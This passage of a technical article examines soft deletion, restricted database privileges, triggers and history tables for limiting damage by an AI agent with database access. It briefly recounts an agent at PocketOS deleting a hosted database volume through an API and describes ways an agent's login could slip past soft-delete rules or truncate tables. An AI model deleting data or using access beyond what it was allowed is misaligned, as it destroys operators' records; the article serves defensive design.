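Another weakness of the filter function is that it restricts only TodoDbUser, by name, and lets everyone else see everything. If the operator later adds a second agent with its own login and copies the grants but forgets to change the function, the new agent will be able to see, restore or overwrite every deleted item. It would be safer to hide deleted rows from all users except named administrators, so that forgetting to list a login gives it too little access.

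An operator who uses the published recipe unchanged can cover some of these gaps in the tool server by turning off `update_record` and `delete_record` for the table and leaving `execute_entity` on for DeleteTodo. The agent then can't use the UPDATE privilege through the server, though the login still has it.

### A tighter version for the bookings table

The car-rental firm can do better by giving its agent no right to change the table directly. The agent's login can read bookings and run a routine that cancels one.

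The agent's login must not own the table. In PostgreSQL, the right to alter or drop a table comes with ownership, and nobody can revoke it separately. An owner can give up its own DELETE privilege, but it can grant the privilege back at any time. Members of a role that owns the table can inherit the same rights. Applications often create their own tables, which makes the application's login the owner. An agent that uses that login can drop the tables, no matter how the operator has set the other privileges.

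An administrator could set up the agent's access like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

-- the agent's login can read bookings but not change them
CREATE ROLE booking_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON public.bookings TO booking_agent;

-- no one can log in as this role; it can change four columns
CREATE ROLE booking_status NOLOGIN;
GRANT SELECT,
      UPDATE (status, status_reason,
              status_changed_at, status_changed_by)
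   ON public.bookings TO booking_status;

CREATE FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(p_id bigint, p_reason text)
RETURNS boolean
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE public.bookings
  SET status            = 'cancelled',
      status_reason     = p_reason,
      status_changed_at = now(),
      status_changed_by = session_user
  WHERE id = p_id
    AND status IN ('requested', 'confirmed');
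  RETURN FOUND;
END;
$$;

REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, text)
   FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, text)
   TO booking_agent;
ALTER FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, text)
   OWNER TO booking_status;

COMMIT;
```

In PostgreSQL, a function is a stored routine that returns a value. This function contains the cancellation statement from the firm's original design, including the check that the booking is still requested or confirmed. The agent supplies a booking number and a reason, and can no longer omit the check.

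SECURITY DEFINER makes the function run with its owner's privileges instead of the caller's, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* explains, so an agent without the UPDATE privilege can still cancel a booking. The choice of owner matters because a programming error in a function owned by an administrator could damage anything in the database. This function's owner, the role `booking_status`, can change only the four status columns, so an error in it couldn't alter a price or remove a row.

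Without precautions, a caller could make such a function act on a decoy table. PostgreSQL looks up table names in a list of places called the search path, and by default it starts with temporary tables, which nearly any user can create. The `SET search_path` line puts temporary tables last, and the full name `public.bookings` specifies which table to use.

The script needs the REVOKE line because PostgreSQL lets every user run a new function by default, even though it gives other users no access to new tables. If a firm forgets to revoke that right, its agent might be able to run a function meant only for staff, such as one that reopens bookings. The whole script is a single transaction, so other users cannot run the function before the REVOKE takes effect.

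The function records `session_user`, the login that connected to the database, as the author of the change. The original statement used `current_user`, which inside this function would be `booking_status` for every cancellation, whoever asked for it.

#### What the agent can and can't do

If the agent sends a DELETE or an UPDATE for the table, PostgreSQL returns a permission-denied error. The error doesn't mention `cancel_booking`, so the prompt or the tool's description should. These instructions only need to guide the agent, because the database permissions limit its mistakes. If the agent calls the function for a completed rental, the function returns false and changes nothing. It also returns false for a booking number that doesn't exist, but the agent can read the table to tell which case applies.

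The agent also needs a function for each of its other permitted transitions, which are entering, confirming and denying a request. Staff need their own functions for completing a rental and for reopening a booking that someone denied or cancelled by mistake, and the agent's login isn't allowed to run them. This is more work than granting UPDATE, and it limits the agent to actions that someone foresaw.

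The function can check only what the table records. The firm allows a cancellation only before the customer has collected the car, but the table has no column for collection. Until the firm adds one, the agent can cancel a booking after the customer has collected the car. The function also does not limit the number of cancellations. An agent that writes its own SQL can call it for every booking it can read, and the function cannot check whether a customer asked for any of these cancellations.

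A firm that finds all this too much work could grant the agent UPDATE on the four status columns directly. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* has an example of such a grant, in which users can change their real name in a table of accounts but get an error if they try to change their user name. At the rental firm, the grant would stop the agent from overwriting customers, dates and prices, but it would still let the agent give any valid status to any number of bookings in one statement.

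Row-level security doesn't close that gap well, because it can't compare a row's old values with its new ones. PostgreSQL checks the existing row against one condition and the proposed row against another. The firm could require that the old status be "requested" or "confirmed" and that the new one be "confirmed", "denied" or "cancelled". Each of those statuses is needed for some permitted transition, but together the conditions would also let the agent deny a booking the firm had already confirmed. SQL Server has the same limitation. Microsoft refers programmers who need such comparisons to triggers, which are routines the database runs automatically when a table's data changes.

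### Updates that make a row disappear

Microsoft's recipe works differently in PostgreSQL, which can refuse an update that would hide a row from the user making it. *Bug* (Albe, 2023), a message to PostgreSQL's developers, described a table with a `deleted` flag. One policy let a user see only rows without the flag, and another let the user update any row. When the user tried to set the flag on the visible rows, PostgreSQL refused with the error "new row violates row-level security policy". Albe thought this was wrong because the policy for reading should not decide what a user can write.

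Other developers replied that the behaviour was intentional. Robert Haas recalled that the part of a table a user can see was meant "to feel like a complete table", where an update never makes a row vanish. Stephen Frost added that they had not wanted things to be able to disappear. Albe accepted this and proposed a way for operators to relax the check, but withdrew the proposal after finding that it didn't fit with how other policies work.

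During the discussion Albe also noticed an exception, which PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* still documents as of July 2026. PostgreSQL checks the new row against the reading policy only if the statement has to read the table, for example to evaluate a condition. An UPDATE that has no condition, sets the flag to a fixed value and returns no data doesn't read any columns, so it skips this check. As a result, PostgreSQL allows a statement that soft-deletes every row under these policies, even though it refuses one that soft-deletes a single chosen row.

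One of the developers, Dean Rasheed, asked whether anyone really needed to update rows and have them disappear. Soft deletion does need this when deleted rows are hidden. In PostgreSQL, an operator can allow it with a SECURITY DEFINER function that sets the flag and is owned by the table's owner, because PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from the table's policies. The bookings table avoids the problem because cancelled bookings stay visible to the agent and to staff.

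### Turning DELETE into UPDATE

PostgreSQL can also accept a DELETE and run a different statement instead. Evil Martians' *Soft deletion with PostgreSQL* does this with rules, which make the database rewrite a statement before running it. One rule on a table of orders replaces each DELETE with an UPDATE that sets a flag. The application's code doesn't have to change, which is useful in an old system where many programs delete data.

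The method needs more rules when tables are linked. In the article's example, each order is linked to a user by a foreign key, a column whose values must match rows in another table. The key has the option ON DELETE CASCADE, which makes PostgreSQL delete a user's orders along with the user. With the first rule in place, deleting a user failed with an error, because PostgreSQL tried to delete the orders and the rule turned that deletion into an update. A second rule turned the deletion of users into an update too, but this left a deleted user's orders active, so the article adds a third rule to flag them.

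The rule depends on a setting that a user can change for the current connection, so that administrators can still delete rows for good. This suits a cooperative team, but an agent that writes its own SQL under a login with the DELETE privilege could also change the setting and then delete rows permanently.

The database's reply can also mislead an agent. In a later version of the design, the application uses a view, a stored query that looks like a table, to leave out deleted orders. When the author deletes order 6 through the view, PostgreSQL hides the order but reports "DELETE 0", meaning it deleted no rows. An agent could reasonably conclude that the order was still active and try something else. Eini's objection to silently replacing one operation with another applies here. The article calls the exercise "a humorous misadventure" and quotes a PostgreSQL author who considers triggers safer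 than rules in most cases.

### Other ways to remove rows

Withholding the DELETE privilege doesn't block every way to remove a row. The table lists what the rental firm has to withhold in PostgreSQL and includes one command from MySQL, another widely used database.

| Command or option | What it removes | What the agent's login must not have |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | Rows that meet a condition | The DELETE privilege |
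| TRUNCATE | Every row in the table | The separate TRUNCATE privilege |
| DROP TABLE | The table and all its rows | Ownership, or membership of the owning role |
| ALTER TABLE with DROP COLUMN | One value from every row | Ownership, or membership of the owning role |
| MERGE with a delete branch | Rows selected by comparison with other data | The DELETE privilege |
| ON DELETE CASCADE | Rows that refer to a deleted row | The DELETE privilege on the other table |
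| REPLACE (MySQL) | An existing row with the same key as a new one | The DELETE privilege |

The TRUNCATE privilege is easy to miss. In PostgreSQL, GRANT ALL gives a login every privilege on a table, so if an operator then revokes only DELETE, the login can still empty the table with TRUNCATE. Row-level security doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to commands that act on a whole table. It is safer to start with no privileges and grant SELECT by name.

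MERGE compares a table with another set of data and can insert, update or delete rows depending on what matches. A program might use it to update a list of bookings to match a partner company's file, deleting any bookings that the file no longer contains. PostgreSQL applies its DELETE policies to these deletions. MySQL's REPLACE adds a row, but if the table already has a row with the same key, MySQL deletes that row first, and any column that the new row doesn't fill in gets its default value.

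Cascading foreign keys need the most care, because they can let a login delete rows from a table on which it has no DELETE privilege. Suppose the firm's bookings table references its customers table with ON DELETE CASCADE. A login that can delete customers but not bookings can then remove a customer's bookings by deleting the customer, since PostgreSQL carries out the cascade with the rights of the bookings table's owner. Row-level security doesn't prevent this, because foreign-key operations bypass its policies. The firm should withhold DELETE on the customers table as well and leave out the cascade. Without the cascade, PostgreSQL will refuse to delete any customer who still has bookings, even when a member of staff tries to.

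## The case for deleting and keeping a copy elsewhere

If the rental firm never deletes a booking, its table fills up with rows that most of its programs have to filter out. Programmers who have worked with such tables for years complain about them, and many would rather delete the row and keep a copy elsewhere.

### Queries that forget the filter

Suppose the firm's manager wants to know how much July's bookings are worth, and a program runs this query:

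```sql
SELECT sum(price)
FROM bookings
WHERE pickup_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-07-31';
```

The total is too high because it includes bookings that customers cancelled and requests that the firm denied. The query needs one more line, `AND status IN ('confirmed', 'completed')`. PostgreSQL reports no error without it, and the wrong total looks as plausible as the right one.

Changelog's *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it* quotes the programmer Brandur Leach, who complained in 2022 that the logic of soft deletion "bleeds out into all parts of your code". Some database libraries automatically add the filter that hides deleted rows. But Hall points out in *The hard truth about soft deletion* that programmers have to remember to add it when they write SQL by hand or access the database from another program. Hall has never worked on a project where everyone always remembered a rule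 like that.

*The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* describes how losing one filter led to double bookings at a company that sold concert tickets. Customers could claim a seat for five minutes while they paid, after which a background job released it. A programmer was moving soft-deleted claims to a separate collection and removed the library that hid them before the move was complete. The job then picked up old claims too and released seats that customers had already paid for. The company had to refund hundreds of double bookings. The programmer admits that soft deletion was not the only cause, since automated tests should have caught the error. As an alternative, the article recommends a product that records data changes, to which the programmer now contributes.

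An agent that writes its own SQL makes such mistakes more likely, because it writes a new query for each question, often with nobody checking it, and has to include the filter every time. A programmer writes the revenue query once, and after someone corrects it, it stays correct. The agent may also act on a wrong result, for example by sending reminders about tomorrow's bookings to customers who cancelled.

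*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models apply a company's own rules when they write queries, though it did not test soft deletion. Nearly all of its 1,066 questions, collected from business users, required knowledge that was in neither the question nor the structure of the database. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 15.9% correctly when it also received documents explaining the rules. A wrong filter was the main fault in 54.6% of 982 failed queries by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max.

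That category covers missing conditions, unnecessary conditions, wrong values and filters on the wrong column, so it doesn't show how often the model left a filter out. Most of the queries were much longer than the one about July's bookings, and newer models would probably do better. Still, giving the model the rule was often not enough. When given the relevant rules in a few short notes, human experts answered 84.0% of a sample of 212 questions correctly, and Claude Code got 20.3% right.

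*RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (2025) describes a case closer to soft deletion, a company database in which a question about "active employees" needs a filter on a status column. The database's structure doesn't document this. The developers had to put more than 400 lines of such rules into the model's prompt.

### Links, constraints and dead rows

Soft deletion also weakens the database's foreign key checks. Suppose the firm has a table of extras, such as child seats, with a foreign key linking each one to a booking. If someone tries to hard-delete a booking that has a child seat, PostgreSQL either blocks the deletion or deletes the seat's row too. If the agent marks the booking as cancelled instead, the key has no effect, because the booking's row still exists. The seat stays reserved for a customer who isn't coming, and a program can add another seat to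 the cancelled booking.

*Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) quotes Leach's complaint that soft deletion means foreign keys are "effectively lost". Programmers have to replace them with their own code, as *AgentR* does when it marks a project and its dependent records as deleted in one transaction. Mistakes in that code can destroy data. Hall warns that with one popular library, if programmers set up soft deletion for a record but not for its dependent records, deleting that record hides it but permanently deletes the dependent ones.

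Unique constraints cause the opposite problem, because they still apply to rows that nobody uses. The firm might add one on the car and the pickup date so that it can't promise the same car twice for the same day. When a customer cancels, her row still occupies that combination, and PostgreSQL rejects the next customer who wants the car. PostgreSQL can limit the rule to live bookings with a partial index:

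```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_pickup_per_car_and_day
ON bookings (car_id, pickup_date)
WHERE status IN ('confirmed', 'completed');
```

This also handles reopened bookings correctly. If the firm has since given the car to someone else, PostgreSQL rejects any attempt to confirm the old booking again. But a programmer has to think of this for every constraint, and not every database supports partial indexes.

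Soft-deleted rows also pile up. Alex B, in *The challenges of soft delete*, estimates that nobody will read 99% of archived records. In one case, Terraform deleted and recreated records on every run until the database held millions of dead rows. Alex B suspects that many projects never decide how long to keep such rows or set up a job to remove them. Storage is cheap, but a database full of dead rows takes longer to restore from a backup after a failure.

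Old rows also complicate changes to a table's structure. If the rental firm starts requiring a driving licence number for every booking, it has to decide what to enter for a booking cancelled two years ago. Restoring a row can be difficult too, because creating it may have involved other systems, such as a payment company that holds the customer's deposit. Alex B's team eventually scrapped its special code for restoring records and put restored records through the same checks as new ones. The rental firm's rule that a reopened booking returns to "requested" has the same purpose.

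Leach also doubted that anyone benefits from all this work. In more than ten years at the cloud company Heroku, the payments company Stripe and a later employer, he knew of nobody who had used soft deletion to undelete anything. But that was in 2022, before companies let language models change their records. An agent that often picks the wrong record will give its operator more to restore.

### A separate table for deleted rows

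Leach's essay, *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, suggested deleting the row and saving its contents in a separate table as JSON, a text format that can hold a row of any shape. At first Leach added the copying step to each deletion query by hand, but later moved it into a trigger. Adapted to the bookings table, the design looks like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE public.deleted_record (
  id          bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
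  table_name  text NOT NULL,
  object_id   bigint NOT NULL,
  data        jsonb NOT NULL,
  deleted_at  timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
  deleted_by  text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user
);

CREATE FUNCTION public.keep_deleted_record() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO public.deleted_record (table_name, object_id, data)
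  VALUES (TG_TABLE_NAME, OLD.id, to_jsonb(OLD));
  RETURN NULL;
END;
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER keep_deleted_record
AFTER DELETE ON public.bookings
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION public.keep_deleted_record();
```

When a program deletes booking 4127, PostgreSQL removes the row and runs the function, which copies the old contents from the variable `OLD` to `deleted_record`. Both steps are in one transaction, so if the copy fails, the deletion fails too. The program sends an ordinary DELETE and gets an accurate reply, which it doesn't get with the rules that silently turn a DELETE into an UPDATE.

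The live table now contains only live rows, so queries need no filter for deleted ones, and foreign keys and unique constraints work normally. The firm can attach the same trigger to the table of extras, so that if deleting a booking also deletes its child seat, PostgreSQL keeps a copy of both. An administrator can put the booking back like this:

```sql
INSERT INTO public.bookings
SELECT b.*
FROM public.deleted_record AS d,
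     jsonb_populate_record(NULL::public.bookings, d.data) AS b
WHERE d.table_name = 'bookings'
  AND d.object_id  = 4127;
```

PostgreSQL checks the restored row like any new one and rejects it if, for example, the table has since gained a required column. If the agent deletes a thousand bookings in one transaction, all the copies have the same `deleted_at` value, because `now()` returns the transaction's start time. The administrator can use that value to restore the bookings together.

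Leach's team moved most of its tables to this design and kept the `deleted_at` column only on a couple of core tables whose deleted records it wanted to retain for an exceptionally long time. After several months, Leach had noticed no problems and never wished for the old column back. He believed the change had prevented dozens of bugs, though he gave no count. His report is good evidence that the trigger causes little trouble in daily use, but it doesn't describe anyone using the trigger to restore data. Alex B would also try a trigger first on a new project.

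Alex B's version also records why a row was deleted. When deleting a customer causes PostgreSQL to delete her bookings too, the copy of each booking records that customer as the cause. But the function stores the cause in a setting that lasts until the transaction ends, so if one DELETE removes a thousand customers, the copies will list the first customer as the cause of all the other deletions. The saved data is still complete, but the wrong cause could mislead an operator investigating an agent's mistake.

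The trigger doesn't catch every way of losing data. According to PostgreSQL's manual, TRUNCATE doesn't fire ON DELETE triggers, so a login with the TRUNCATE privilege can empty the table without leaving any copies. Dropping the table doesn't fire them either. An UPDATE that blanks out a customer's name also leaves no copy, because the trigger runs only on DELETE.

Programs can also save the copies outside the database. One team Alex B worked with had its application notify another service of each deletion, and that service stored the record as a file. Bugs in the application lost records more than once, and an agent that sends SQL directly to the database would bypass the application. Another method reads deletions from the database's own log and sends them to a separate store. It catches deletions from every program, but by default PostgreSQL's log identifies a deleted row only by its key,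 so the firm would first have to configure the table to log whole rows. If the receiving program stops, the unread log can fill the main database's disk and crash the database.

### What defenders of soft deletion reply

In an online discussion of Alex B's article, an engineer who works in banking disagreed and argued for keeping deleted rows in the live table. The engineer said that anyone who sees a `deleted_at` column knows how to query the table, whereas nothing in a live table shows that its deleted rows are stored elsewhere. Reports and administrators' pages can also use the same data. Deleted rows are usually few compared with live ones and seldom slow anything down. Deletions are easy to undo because the row's links to other tables are still in place, though the engineer had rarely needed to undo one.

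Others in the discussion disagreed about speed. One had seen queries become noticeably slower on tables where 50–70% of the rows were soft-deleted, and another replied that a better index would fix this. Several recommended a view that applies the filter once for everyone. *What Are Soft Deletes, and How Are They Implemented?*, a guide for SQL Server users, adds that soft deletion makes it easier to reconcile data after a switch to a standby server, presumably because a flagged row shows that someone deleted it, while a missing row may never have reached the standby.

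A view is a good way to prevent forgotten filters, but the rental firm would need more than one, because its revenue report must leave out cancelled bookings and its report on cancellation fees must include them. The firm could create a view for each purpose, named for that purpose, and have the agent use these views for its reports.

The defenders have the better case on bookings, because a cancellation is part of the firm's business and the clerk needs to see it. An archive that only administrators can read would hide the agent's mistake from the clerk, just as a hidden flag would. The critics are more convincing about rows that fit none of the firm's statuses, such as duplicate requests, because keeping them only clutters the table. The firm could let the agent delete these rows and have a trigger save a copy.

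### Restoring the database from a backup

Hall suggests that reliable, regular backups may be enough for a company that worries only about losing important data. Point-in-time recovery, which combines a base backup with a saved log of later changes, protects against much more than a trigger does. An operator can use it to undo a TRUNCATE, a DROP TABLE or an UPDATE that overwrote every price.

Suppose the agent deletes forty bookings at 14:05 on Tuesday and someone notices on Thursday. The operator rebuilds the database on a second machine as it stood at 14:04 and copies the forty rows into the live database, which has since taken two more days of bookings. This is a lot of work for forty rows, and the operator first has to find out when the mistake happened. If nobody notices for two months, the firm will need a base backup more than two months old and every log file since then.

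The log has to reach safe storage too. PostgreSQL saves a log file elsewhere only once the file is complete, normally at 16 megabytes. On a quiet system that can take a long time, and if the disk fails in the meantime, the latest changes are lost. A setting can close unfinished files on a schedule, and according to the manual, an interval of about a minute is reasonable. Operators also have to watch for failures, because log files that PostgreSQL can't save pile up until the disk is full and the database shuts down.

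A standby server can take over when the main server fails, but it can't replace a backup because it normally copies every change within moments, including a mistaken deletion. Pigsty, which packages PostgreSQL with tools for running it, points out that a standby set to lag behind can help if someone notices the mistake before the standby applies it. After that, the operator needs the backup and the log.

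### Railway's 48-hour delay

A system can also accept a deletion and carry it out later. Since well before the incident, Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, had kept storage volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them in its dashboard, in case the customer changed their mind. But deletions through the API took effect immediately, and the agent at PocketOS used the API.

Railway changed the API within days. It announced in *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May 2026, that volume deletions over the API now also wait 48 hours, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can't destroy data with a single request. The old API call had also deleted the volume's backups, which made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays that deletion too, according to Abdelwahab. The company calls all this soft deletion, but the term is accurate only for the 48 hours before the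 data is permanently deleted.

Programs that used the old API call didn't have to change, because the call still returns a success response. This confused some customers. In August 2026, a Railway user, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's command-line program reported deleting a leftover volume of about 116 megabytes, but the volume still appeared in the list. The user tried five ways to delete it, including attaching it to a new service and deleting that service. Railway replied that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period.

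The user accepted this and suggested a clearer message, "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the search after one attempt. About a week later, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, another customer, alfer-svg (2026), reported the same problem after trying six ways to delete the volume postgres-volume-R-MM. The project's live data was on another volume, postgres-volume, which the customer asked Railway's staff not to touch.

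An agent would receive the same misleading replies. It might also conclude that the deletion had failed and try a broader one. Because the two names are so similar, each further attempt risks deleting the wrong volume. A system that delays deletions should therefore report that the deletion is scheduled, when it will happen and how to cancel it.

Customers also have to know how to get their data back. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a team that accidentally deleted a volume holding a development database it still used. The volume remained in the list with a deletion date and the status "Ready", so the team attached it to a service and tried to open it, but this failed because Railway freezes volumes during the waiting period. The team lost the data because it didn't use the restoration link that Railway emails to a workspace's administrators.

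The wait can cause problems even when the deletion was intended. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't reinstall a program because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit. Customers had also run into this before the API change. In *volume limit applied on 10 volumes*, ddsna reached the limit because volumes awaiting deletion still counted. Railway gives customers no way to shorten the wait, which is inconvenient for them but also means that an agent can't find an override and skip it.

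Other companies handle deleted volumes differently. NetApp, which makes data storage systems, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default. Akamai warns its cloud customers in *Delete a volume* that they can't undo the deletion.

A 48-hour delay suits a whole database because people quickly notice when one disappears, as PocketOS's customers did the next morning. The delay would help much less with a single booking. If the agent deletes a reservation for next month, the first person to notice may be the customer at the counter, weeks after the data has gone. The rental firm would have to keep deleted bookings at least until their return dates had passed, and preferably until customers had stopped disputing their bills.

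### Keeping the copy out of the agent's reach

A copy protects the firm only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. In the trigger design, the SECURITY DEFINER line means the agent's login needs no privileges on `deleted_record`. Without that line, the firm would have to let the agent add rows to that table, and the agent could enter false copies. The agent's login also must not own the bookings table, since a table's owner can switch off its triggers.

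Even with those precautions, both tables are in the same database on the same disk, so the firm also needs a backup on another system, under an account whose password the agent can't find. According to Pigsty, point-in-time recovery works after the loss of a whole site only if the stored backups survive. The database server has to send its log files to the backup system, and it is safest if the server can add files there but not change or remove them.

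The firm also has to delete old copies eventually, to save space and to meet legal limits on how long it may keep personal data. A scheduled job can remove everything in `deleted_record` older than, for example, 90 days. The job needs the privilege that the firm has withheld from the agent, so it should run under its own login, on a machine where the agent can't read the password.

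## The case for never overwriting: append-only history and audit trails

The trigger that copies deleted rows does nothing when the agent cancels a booking, because a cancellation is an UPDATE. The row stays in the table, but the new status, reason, time and login overwrite the old ones. In the Hacker News discussion of Alex B's article, one programmer recalled an argument that soft deletion was a half measure, since it doesn't save data lost through updates. Another wrote that a bank that keeps deleted records but loses track of amended ones still can't audit its data.

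### 240 cancelled bookings

Suppose one of the rental firm's vans is damaged, and a manager asks the agent to cancel its August bookings. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The agent uses the firm's cancellation function, but it forgets to add `AND car_id = 31`:

```sql
SELECT public.cancel_booking(id, 'Vehicle damaged')
FROM public.bookings
WHERE pickup_date BETWEEN '2026-08-01' AND '2026-08-31';
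```

This cancels the van's bookings and 240 bookings for other cars. The function allows every change because each booking was either confirmed or requested.

| The 240 other bookings | Confirmed | Requested | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| After the mistake | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The table still has every row, and the firm can find the affected bookings because they all show the same time, login and reason. But the table doesn't show which 180 of the 240 had been confirmed. If the firm marks all 240 as confirmed, it promises cars to 60 customers whose requests nobody has checked. If it moves them all back to "requested", 180 customers who already had a promise must compete for cars with 60 who didn't.

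The firm could search its confirmation emails, or rebuild the database from a backup as it stood before the mistake. It is much easier to look up the old statuses in a history table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE public.booking_history (
  entry_id    bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  booking_id  bigint NOT NULL,
  operation   text NOT NULL,
  old_row     jsonb,
  new_row     jsonb,
  changed_at  timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
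  login       text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  acting_for  text DEFAULT current_setting('rental.acting_for', true),
  statement   text DEFAULT current_query()
);

CREATE FUNCTION public.record_booking_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO public.booking_history
         (booking_id, operation, old_row, new_row)
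  VALUES (COALESCE(NEW.id, OLD.id), TG_OP,
          to_jsonb(OLD), to_jsonb(NEW));
  RETURN NULL;
END;
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER record_booking_change
AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON public.bookings
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION public.record_booking_change();
```

Whenever a program adds, changes or deletes a booking, PostgreSQL now stores the whole row as it was before and after. An administrator can use the stored rows to give each booking its old status back:

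```sql
UPDATE public.bookings AS b
SET status            = h.old_row ->> 'status',
    status_reason     = 'Restored after mistaken cancellation',
    status_changed_at = now(),
    status_changed_by = session_user
FROM public.booking_history AS h
WHERE h.booking_id = b.id
  AND h.changed_at = b.status_changed_at
  AND h.changed_at BETWEEN '2026-07-14 14:05' AND '2026-07-14 14:06'
  AND b.status_reason = 'Vehicle damaged'
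  AND b.car_id <> 31;
```

The condition that compares `changed_at` with `status_changed_at` skips any booking whose status someone has changed since the mistaken cancellation. The trigger also records the repair, so the history shows both the 240 mistaken cancellations and the 240 corrections.

This repair skips the firm's rule that a reopened booking must go through the availability check again, so it is suitable only if someone notices the mistake within minutes. If the firm has since given one of the cars to another customer, the unique index on cars and pickup dates rejects the whole statement. Staff can then use the history to reopen the 180 confirmed bookings first, followed by the 60 requests.

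### Soft deletion and append-only models

After Oren Eini criticised soft deletes in 2009, some readers brought up append-only models. He replied in *Soft Deletes aren’t Append Only model* that the two are different. A soft delete changes an existing row, whereas programs that use an append-only model can only insert new ones. A bank that corrects a mistaken transfer with a second transfer follows this model.

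Eini had worked on both kinds of system and much preferred append-only ones. They keep a constant trail of changes, and a user can undo any change by loading an earlier version and saving it as usual. They can also show what the data looked like last month.

Eini also described the drawbacks of an append-only model. A link to a record has to specify the latest version as well as the record's number. Querying the history directly gets complicated, so reports almost always need a separate, simpler copy of the data. He warned programmers not to hide the model behind an interface that appears to update and delete.

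The rental firm's design is a compromise. Programs still overwrite the bookings table, which keeps everyday queries simple, while the history table only grows.

### Ways to keep the history

#### Triggers

In DoltHub's *So you want Soft Deletes?*, a trigger copies deleted employee rows into a second table with the same columns. A programmer who adds a column to the employees table must also add it to the second table and the trigger. The rental firm avoids these extra changes by storing each row as JSON.

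Programmers on Hacker News disagreed about triggers. One had worked on a system, begun in about 1991, that used triggers to keep its archive tables up to date. The history was always available, and the current tables never became slow. Another, who had worked with databases for an entire career, hated triggers because nobody takes responsibility for them and they fill up with slow code. A trigger that only inserts one row is fairly easy to manage.

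The bigger weakness is security. HackerNoon's *Stop building fragile audit trails* warns that a privileged user can disable a trigger and that an attacker can edit the audit table. In PostgreSQL, the owner of the audited table can disable its trigger, and the owner of the audit table can edit its rows.

#### Temporal tables

SQL Server can keep the history without a trigger. In a system-versioned temporal table, each row has two time columns that show when that version of the row was current. When a program updates or deletes a row, SQL Server moves the old version to a history table. According to Microsoft's *Getting started with system-versioned temporal tables*, programs can keep reading and changing the table as before.

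Microsoft's *Create a system-versioned temporal table* shows how to add this to an existing table of insurance policies. The same commands for a bookings table in SQL Server would be:

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA History;
GO
ALTER TABLE dbo.bookings ADD
  version_start datetime2 GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW START HIDDEN
    CONSTRAINT df_bookings_start DEFAULT SYSUTCDATETIME(),
  version_end datetime2 GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW END HIDDEN
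    CONSTRAINT df_bookings_end
    DEFAULT CAST('9999-12-31 23:59:59.9999999' AS datetime2),
  PERIOD FOR SYSTEM_TIME (version_start, version_end);
GO
ALTER TABLE dbo.bookings
SET (SYSTEM_VERSIONING = ON (HISTORY_TABLE = History.bookings));
```

An administrator can then add `FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF` and a time to a query to see the bookings as they were before the agent's mistake.

A temporal table records values and times, but not who made a change. The rental firm's old rows include `status_changed_by`, which helps identify who cancelled a booking. But if someone hard-deletes a booking, the history keeps the last version of the row and doesn't record who deleted it.

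While versioning is on, nobody can delete rows from the history table, according to MSSQLTips' *Security benefits for SQL Server temporal tables part 2*. But an administrator can turn versioning off, and Microsoft's *Stopping system-versioning on a system-versioned temporal table* warns that users with sufficient permissions can then change the history or delete it permanently. Microsoft's maintenance example turns versioning off, removes part of the history and turns versioning back on in one transaction, so someone who checks the table later will find versioning on.

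To turn off versioning on a temporal table, a login needs CONTROL, the highest permission on a table, on both the main table and its history table, according to SQL Studies' *Permissions required for developing with Temporal Tables* (2017). An agent with a restricted login won't have this permission, but a coding agent that uses a developer's login might.

#### Ledger and immutable tables

SQL Server 2022 introduced ledger tables, which can't be turned back into ordinary tables. This prevents an attacker from temporarily switching off the protection, according to Microsoft's *Updatable ledger tables*. The database keeps every earlier version of a row and the number of the transaction that replaced it, which an investigator can use to look up the time and the user. The ledger records an update as a DELETE of the old version followed by an INSERT of the new one, so anyone counting deletions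 has to exclude those that come from updates.

An operator can also create an append-only ledger table, which accepts only inserts. Microsoft's *Using Ledger in Azure SQL Database* demonstrates one that logs who enters and leaves an arcade room. When the author tries to correct a recorded time, SQL Server blocks the change and returns an error.

Oracle's immutable tables also accept new rows but no changes to existing ones. Oracle's *DBMS_IMMUTABLE_TABLE* lists human error among the things these tables protect against, so they suit an agent that makes honest mistakes. The operator sets a retention period, and nobody can delete a row through the database until that period ends. Oracle's *Blockchain* describes a newer feature that can log every change to an ordinary table in a protected one, so the rental firm could keep its bookings table as it is.

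Oracle notes that someone could abuse this protection to fill the disk with data that nobody can delete, and it now requires a special privilege to set very long retention periods. An agent stuck in a loop could do the same by accident, so the firm should limit how many changes its agent can make in an hour.

#### Event logs

In an event log, programs never store a booking's current status. They store events, such as "customer 88 requested a car" and "the firm confirmed it", and the database works out the status from them. Programmers call this event sourcing. In PostgreSQL, a view can pick out the latest event for each booking:

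```sql
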